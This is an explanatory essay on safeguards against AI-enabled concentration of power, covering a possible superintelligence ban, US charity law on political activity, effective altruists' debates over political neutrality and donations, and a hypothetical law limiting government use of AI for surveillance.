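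A visible safeguard would have the opposite effect. If both men knew that the army's machines would refuse to take part in a coup, each could safely wait. Campaigners therefore have reason to present a remedy with each threat they describe, and to prefer safeguards that everyone can verify. Publicity carries another risk, since people who would gain from concentrated power may organise against the safeguards once they understand their purpose.

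Measures against companies can strengthen governments, and vice versa. If officials can inspect every AI company and halt its work, executives will struggle to plot in secret, but a president who controls the inspectors can threaten any company that won't help him. Someone who fears presidents more than executives might want to keep AI out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of that, because officials without good AI of their own might be unable to supervise companies that have it.

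The best way to avoid both problems is to share new powers among bodies that don't answer to the same person. For example, if companies had to report the capabilities of their best models, the reports could go to the legislature, the courts and the executive at the same time. This would leak more secrets than reporting to one agency, and several bodies would respond more slowly in an emergency. Sharing powers might not help much in a country where one party controlled all of the bodies.

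### Banning superintelligence

One reader praised Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours but complained that it left out what they considered the best remedy, a stopgap ban on superintelligent AI until people know how to use it well. The omission does seem strange, because a ban would directly prevent one of the main dangers in the profile, an intelligence explosion that gives one developer far better AI than everyone else. A ban would also reduce the risk of AI takeover, whereas some other remedies involve a trade-off between that risk and the risk of power concentration.

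A ban on superintelligence would not prevent every kind of power concentration, though. A president with an obedient robot army wouldn't need superintelligence to overthrow a democracy, and companies could replace most workers with AI that was no better than a competent human at each job. People who favour a ban would still need law-following AI, audits and some plan for sharing wealth.

The main objection is that enforcing a ban could itself concentrate power. Someone would have to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and punish violators, and a worldwide ban would need a way to deal with countries that refused. Governments might also exempt their own military research. An exemption for one country would be the worst result, because that country could legally develop the banned technology while the ban kept everyone else from catching up.

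A ban on superintelligence would be much less dangerous if it had no exemptions. Inspectors don't need superintelligence to stop others from building it, and without it they would still depend on human staff, taxpayers and cooperating governments, any of whom could refuse to support an abuse of power.

International nuclear inspectors work in roughly this way. They have no nuclear weapons, and nobody seriously fears they will take over the world. But they can't force a determined state to comply. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agency strong enough to prevent that would have needed the power to coerce a government. Requiring more countries to approve each use of that power would make it harder for one ruler to abuse, but also harder for the agency to act in time.

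## Whether effective altruists should stay politically neutral

The coups report puts heads of state among the people most likely to seize power with AI. To estimate that danger in a particular country, one has to judge its leader, including whether he obeys court orders and would leave office after losing an election. Most organisations in effective altruism avoid such judgements in public. They discuss what a hypothetical president might do with an army of robots, but rarely discuss what the current president seems likely to do.

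They have legal and strategic reasons for keeping quiet, and the legal ones cover less than people often assume.

### What charity law forbids and allows

Many of the movement's American organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. They pay no federal income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, Congress forbids them to take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office, as the IRS's *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention* explains. A charity that endorses a candidate could lose its exemption and owe special taxes, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*.

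*Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers* (2024), written by employees of American and British charities, describes how far the ban on election campaigning by charities reaches. An American charity can't comment on a candidate's qualifications, lend a campaign its office, or send staff to knock on doors in its name. Even the phrase "holding elected officials accountable" could sound like disapproval of a candidate. The ban also covers groups that charities fund, such as a student society with a charity's grant.

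Charities can take positions on issues and do a limited amount of lobbying for particular laws. Under one optional test, a charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity with a budget of $2 million could therefore spend $250,000. It could use the money to press Congress for limits on AI surveillance, as long as it didn't tell people how to vote.

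The ban concerns only candidates, so a charity may say that a president broke the law, although this becomes riskier close to an election. Its employees may also campaign and donate as private citizens. They are advised to keep this separate from their work email, the charity's mailing lists and its events, because a disclaimer may not be enough if they reached the audience through their job.

Other kinds of non-profit have more freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, the limits on political activity depend on which part of the section an organisation falls under. A "social welfare" organisation under 501(c)(4) can support candidates if this isn't its main activity, but its donors get no tax deduction. British charities may campaign for policies that serve their purpose but may not back a party.

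The tax agency decides how strictly to enforce these rules. In July 2025 it agreed to a settlement that would have let two churches discuss politics freely without losing their exemption. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on 31 March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Government's *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling* (2026) concludes that the decision is now up to the agency. A charity that criticises the president can't count on the same leniency, since the agency's leaders answer to him. Fear of stricter enforcement could explain why a charity would stay well inside the legal limits, but the law does not stop anyone from studying whether American democracy is in trouble.

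### Other reasons for staying neutral

The EA Forum allows political posts but keeps some of them off its front page. Its moderators explain in *Politics on the EA Forum* that partisan discussion takes up a lot of a community's attention and tends to polarise it. Posts for or against a candidate stay off the front page, as do posts about policies with only a thin connection to the movement's main causes. Posts about general systems for scoring candidates, or about policies directly tied to a core cause, can appear there. The moderators reserve the right to make exceptions, and give the example of a "Destroy Human Civilization" party whose candidate is leading the polls in a country with nuclear weapons.

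Longview Philanthropy went further by refusing to fund partisan or electoral projects in its 2026 call. It warned applicants that people could misinterpret and politicise work on power concentration, and asked them to show they understood this risk.

The main strategic worry is that AI safety will become one party's cause. Suppose a law limiting the government's use of AI has a 30% chance of passing if both parties help to write it, and would then survive changes of government. A bill from one party has a 60% chance of passing, but the other party will repeal it as soon as it wins an election. If each party has an even chance of winning each election, the partisan bill has only a 15% chance of still being law after two elections (60% × 50% × 50%). Laws are often harder to repeal than in this example. Republicans promised for seven years to repeal Barack Obama's health insurance law but failed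 to do so in 2017. But a limit on the president's powers is easier to undo in practice, because the president can stop enforcing it.

Neutral people can also work for whoever wins. In a 2020 forum debate, *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?*, a commenter wrote that the movement had a few thousand members, many of whom hoped to take technical jobs in government and improve policy without starting political fights. The commenter compared moving them into partisan politics to sending people who normally use scalpels into battle with machine guns. If voters came to see concern for the long term as partisan, the commenter added, opponents might start fighting measures that would otherwise have passed unnoticed.

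Politics is also crowded. Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and its allies raised about $2 billion in 2024. Another $10 million would have increased that by 0.5%, but would have paid for the Future of Life Institute's whole programme on power concentration two and a half times over. A sympathetic commenter on *EAs shouldn't talk about most politics* summarised the argument: popular issues already get plenty of effort, people who have picked a side are hard to move, and an organisation that takes a side loses the goodwill of half the public on issues where it could have done more.

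Finally, party loyalty can damage people's reasoning. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* warns that people stop asking whether a claim is true once it has become a sign of group membership. It adds that nonpartisan people need not be centrists and can still take strong positions.

Effective altruists have particular reason to worry about this because they already agree with each other so much. In their 2019 survey, under 1% of respondents called themselves right-wing, and another 18% chose centre right, libertarian or "other". The 2020 essay treated this as a sign that the movement could oppose Donald Trump without splitting. A commenter replied that the agreement was weak evidence that Trump was bad, since most members were young, read the same things and might lose friends by dissenting. He opposed Trump too, but feared that members who disagreed would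 leave and the rest would become even more uniform. He had seen this happen in the other direction on a similar forum, where he believed most participants ended up voting for Trump.

The best argument for neutrality in research on power concentration is that a researcher who already dislikes a president will find it easy to imagine him staging a coup, and colleagues who share the dislike won't catch the mistake. But the remedy is to have more people with different politics check the work, which they can do only if someone writes the analysis down.

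### Lintz on the cost of silence

Alex Lintz's *Politics is an EA blindspot* (August 2025) makes the fullest case against the existing norms. Lintz thinks the US government is probably the most consequential actor for any cause that effective altruists care about. He says most members of the movement should remain nonpartisan, but argues that they underestimate the disadvantages of doing so.

One drawback of staying neutral is that people misread the lack of political discussion. Effective altruists often defer to senior figures, so a newcomer who sees nobody important discussing politics on the forum or the 80,000 Hours website may conclude that it doesn't matter much, even though senior people may be discussing it a great deal in private. Lintz therefore suggests that the hosts of events and discussions say openly that they restrict political speech for other reasons, not because they think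 politics is unimportant.

Neutrality also keeps people ignorant about politics, because few publish political analysis that others could build on or correct. Lintz says most of the community did not foresee the early 2025 cuts to foreign aid, which he thinks were probably the largest event in global health this decade. He also thinks some people still plan as if the United States behaved as it did under Joe Biden, with a few Republican touches. That mistake could be serious for someone who works on AI-enabled coups, because a proposal to give the government control of AI companies looks very different depending on how much one trusts the people who will run it.

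Neutrality also closes off some careers, because people often get jobs in a new administration by working on the campaign. Research that has to be political gets little funding, since most donors want to support nonpartisan charities or are legally limited to them.

Lintz would like more advocacy movements to try bipartisanship instead of nonpartisanship, with open partisans in both parties who trust each other on the shared cause. He gives the cryptocurrency industry and the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC as successful examples. He admits that effective altruists would probably lean towards one side and says he doesn't know what to do about it. If 1% of a 5,000-person movement were right-wing, that would be 50 people, and only some of them would want to be Republican operatives.

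Readers complained that the essay had shown politics to be important but not that effective altruists could change much. One doubted that friendlier members of Congress would have stopped the aid cuts unless they had been willing to sacrifice a great deal for foreign aid. This is a reasonable objection to spending large sums on politics. It is a weaker objection to Lintz's request for analysis, because an organisation that expects a cut or a change of government can prepare for it even if it can't prevent it.

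### Supporting particular candidates

Effective altruists were already arguing over candidates in October 2020, when a forum member posted recommendations for helping Democrats in the presidential election. Readers voted the post's score down almost to zero within 12 hours. The member withdrew it and wrote *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?*, which argued that Trump had undermined several of the movement's causes, including pandemic preparedness, global health and the protection of democracy. It added that ordinary elections might already attract too much effort for more to be worthwhile, but that this one was exceptional.

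The author's most original proposal was a panel, similar to a grantmaking committee, that would decide when the movement should support or oppose a candidate. It would consider how closely the candidate's aims matched the movement's, how much difference the election result would make, and whether getting involved could backfire. Members of the movement might also vote to approve or veto the panel's choices. The panel would probably judge more carefully than people do in a heated forum thread. But no 501(c)(3) charity could run it, and it would give the movement an official political line, which is what the critics most wanted to avoid.

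Two years later, effective altruists tried to elect one of their own, Carrick Flynn, a researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon. Donors helped make his primary campaign one of the best funded in American history. He lost, with about half as many votes as the winner. Most of the discussion that followed was about how to win next time, but *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argued that holding office would be useless or harmful for the movement and that members should try to influence existing politicians instead. The money may also have hurt Flynn. Much of his support came from a group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some voters may have seen Flynn as an outsider's candidate.

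*American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (late 2025) again made the case for donations. For readers who cared about AI safety, it recommended Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, two state legislators who had promoted AI regulation and were running for Congress. For others, it mostly recommended moderate Democrats in competitive seats.

Its reply to the complaint that politics is crowded relies on the legal limit on donations, which is $7,000 per person to each federal candidate, half for the primary and half for the general election. A billionaire can therefore give a candidate no more than a well-paid engineer can, and 100 engineers can give $700,000 that one rich donor can't replace. In most of effective altruism, one rich donor can replace many smaller ones, since more than half the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which is mostly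 funded by one person. Candidates also pay less for advertising than outside groups do, so money given directly to them buys more of it.

This shows that small donors can add something, but not how much. The essay concedes that nobody knows what it costs to change a vote. One reader found the essay convincing but asked why a political donation should do more good than the same money spent on AI safety research or malaria nets, a comparison the essay had not tried to make.

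Political donations are public, so they may also hurt donors' careers. The essay says that anyone willing and able to work in the Trump administration should not donate and should probably take the job, because officials who said no to Trump were a large part of what restrained him in his first term. In *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, Stein-Perlman (2025) thought that for almost everyone the direct effects of large donations far outweigh the harm to their careers, but advised people who might really work in a Republican administration to think before giving to Democrats. If the people most worried about a coup all gave up the chance to serve, the administration would have fewer officials willing to refuse to take part in one.

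### Whether American democracy is in danger

The 2025 essay on donations says Trump attempted a coup after losing the 2020 election and is now gathering power in the presidency. It accuses him of replacing independent officials with loyalists, prosecuting people who had investigated him, refusing to spend money Congress had approved and openly defying up to a third of court orders against him. It also cites a Metaculus forecast of a 10% chance that the United States would no longer be a democracy by 2030, though few people had contributed. An anonymous forum contributor thought some democratic backsliding was very likely, perhaps to a system in which elections continue but the opposition competes on unfair terms.

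Others think this is badly wrong. A commenter on the donation essay wrote that Trump's second term was looking very good for American democracy. He argued that prosecutors and officials hold great power over citizens and are accountable only because they answer to a president whom voters can remove, so a president who takes control of them is restoring democracy. He did not believe the figure about court orders. He granted that prosecuting opponents had done damage but blamed Democrats for starting it. He referred to Trump's "attempted coup" in 2020, but thought the later changes might strengthen democracy more than the attempt had weakened it.

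In other forum discussions, sceptics have argued that Trump won't interfere with elections or seek a third term, or that left-leaning newspapers report authoritarianism on the right and ignore it on the left. Some also distrust academic measures of democracy. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, scores countries using expert ratings, and one critic thinks the experts have a clear partisan bias.

Some of this disagreement is about checkable facts, such as whether officials carried out a particular court order. Much of the rest is about what democracy requires. People who think it mainly requires voters to control the government will welcome a president who can dismiss officials, while people who think it also requires limits on whoever wins will be alarmed. But the first group depends even more on fair elections, because elections are the only check they rely on. Both groups should therefore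 worry about an AI system that could find and harass opposition organisers before a vote. People who distrust unelected officials have a further reason not to let those officials use such a system freely.

### Outside the United States

Most people in the world don't have to decide whether to stay neutral between Democrats and Republicans, because they can't vote in American elections and only citizens and permanent residents may donate to American candidates. But they would still be affected by what an American president did with the most powerful AI. They might reasonably want European or Canadian organisations to be more outspoken, since American tax law doesn't bind organisations that take no money from American charities. However, the 2024 advice warns anyone who campaigns in a foreign country to be very careful if they hope to get a visa or work permit there.

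Concern about backsliding extends beyond the United States. The announcement of Jinesis Lab's *Democracy Defense Breakfast*, held alongside the EA Global conference in London, cites V-Dem's count of 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 12 becoming more democratic. One guest was from Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that advises donors and has a portfolio of groups that defend democracy. The breakfast was meant to connect this kind of work with research on lock-in. European effective altruists have therefore begun to treat the defence of democracy as an ordinary cause for donations, without first agreeing about Trump.

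### The dispute over EA Global San Francisco

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum and the EA Global conferences. After the 2026 conference in San Francisco, a forum commenter alleged that the Centre had barred any talk or event on democracy there, citing charity law. The commenter, who had helped organise an unofficial democracy event nearby, suspected that the Centre was really afraid of angering the administration. The commenter later added that someone at the Centre who had not helped set the policy thought haste a more likely explanation than strategy.

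Another attendee wrote that they had heard about an unofficial "Democracy Unconference" in San Francisco. This second-hand account supports the claim that the event took place, but it is little evidence of whether the Centre for Effective Altruism had banned anything. The Centre does not appear to have explained itself publicly. In its general policy, *Moderation and Content*, the Centre says that it wants spaces where people can think carefully and that it can provide them without taking a position on which cause or strategy is best.

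If the allegation is true, charity law is a poor reason for such a broad rule, since a talk about how democracies fail isn't a campaign for a candidate. The organisers might still have worried that a speaker would tell the audience how to vote in that year's congressional elections. They could have dealt with this by giving speakers written rules and inviting people from both parties, which is close to the 2024 advice for local groups. If they feared the government, their caution is easier to understand, but they should have said so, because how free the movement felt to speak was important for members to know.

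Similar complaints about the forum are easier to check because its rules are public. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, a writer objected in 2024 that moderators had kept an openly partisan post off the front page, even though the election would probably matter more to the movement's causes than anything else that year. A commenter noted that the forum had allowed several very heated threads about Nonlinear, an organisation that former employees had accused of mistreating them. The rule that kept the post off the front page therefore singles out party politics from other subjects that make people angry. A *Guide to norms on the Forum* still included it in 2026.

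### A limit on AI surveillance as a test

Effective altruists have discussed three options between silence and open support for a party: safeguards that bind every government, separate political organisations, and lines that would trigger action if a leader crossed them. A hypothetical law can illustrate all three. It would forbid federal agencies from using AI to combine a citizen's location, bank and phone records without a judge's warrant. The system would log every search, and the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee could read the log. The president could not waive any of these rules.

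A charity could draft this law and lobby for it within the spending limits. Longview Philanthropy invited such proposals, including model laws on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and rules requiring the government to disclose what data it buys from commercial brokers. The law would also publicly settle a question that Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over in court. Both parties could support it, Republicans because of their experience under Biden and Democrats because they fear Trump.

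But the law could be neutrally worded and still not affect both parties equally. If Congress passed it in 2027, it would restrain Trump first, and his supporters might well see it as an attack on him. He could also veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. A party with 55 senators would still need 12 from the other side. Limiting a president against his will therefore requires a good number of votes from his own party, which is a strong practical reason not to make the cause partisan.

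The drafters could make agreement easier by having the law start on 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office. Trump can't be elected again, so neither party would know whose president the law would restrain. But this would leave two years without the law's protection. Someone who thinks the next president is as likely to abuse AI as Trump should accept the delay, while someone who thinks the danger lies mainly with Trump should not. So even choosing a start date requires the kind of judgement about an individual that neutral organisations try to avoid.

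Separate political organisations could do what the charity can't. A 501(c)(4) group might run advertisements against members of Congress who voted the law down, and individual donors could support candidates who had promised to vote for it. The charity's researchers would stay out of this and could keep advising both parties. The separation would be legally sound, but journalists and opponents would soon notice if both organisations had the same donors and recruited at the same conferences. The movement already has this problem, because its largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, publicly opposed Trump in 2016 and 2020. Two political groups, one Republican and one Democratic, would be more convincing than one. The Republican group would probably have to recruit conservatives who cared about surveillance and had never heard of effective altruism.

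The last idea is to decide in advance what would justify giving up neutrality. After the San Francisco conference, a forum member asked readers to write down the specific, observable event that would make them treat authoritarianism as a top priority. The forum's exception for a party that wants to destroy civilisation is such a threshold, but too extreme to be useful. For the surveillance law, an organisation might commit to publicly accusing a president by name if he searched opposition candidates' records without warrants and then ignored a final court order to stop.

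A commitment like this is most credible if the organisation makes it before anyone knows which party's president will be the first to test it. It helps prevent both panic about a leader one dislikes and repeated excuses to wait. It works badly against a leader who moves in small steps and stays just short of the threshold. He might, for example, ignore a lower court, delay his appeal until after the election, and then obey. The organisation could respond by setting several lower thresholds with milder responses, such as commissioning a legal review after the first ignored order. Even after a president crossed a threshold, a 501(c)(3) group could accuse him of breaking the law but still couldn't legally campaign against him or his chosen successor.

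Secret surveillance is harder to deal with, because a threshold is useless if nobody can see when a leader has crossed it. The log in the hypothetical law would help, since members of both parties could read it and at least some would have a reason to speak up. Neutral safeguards are therefore worth passing early, while a leader still depends on Congress and before his opponents need the evidence.
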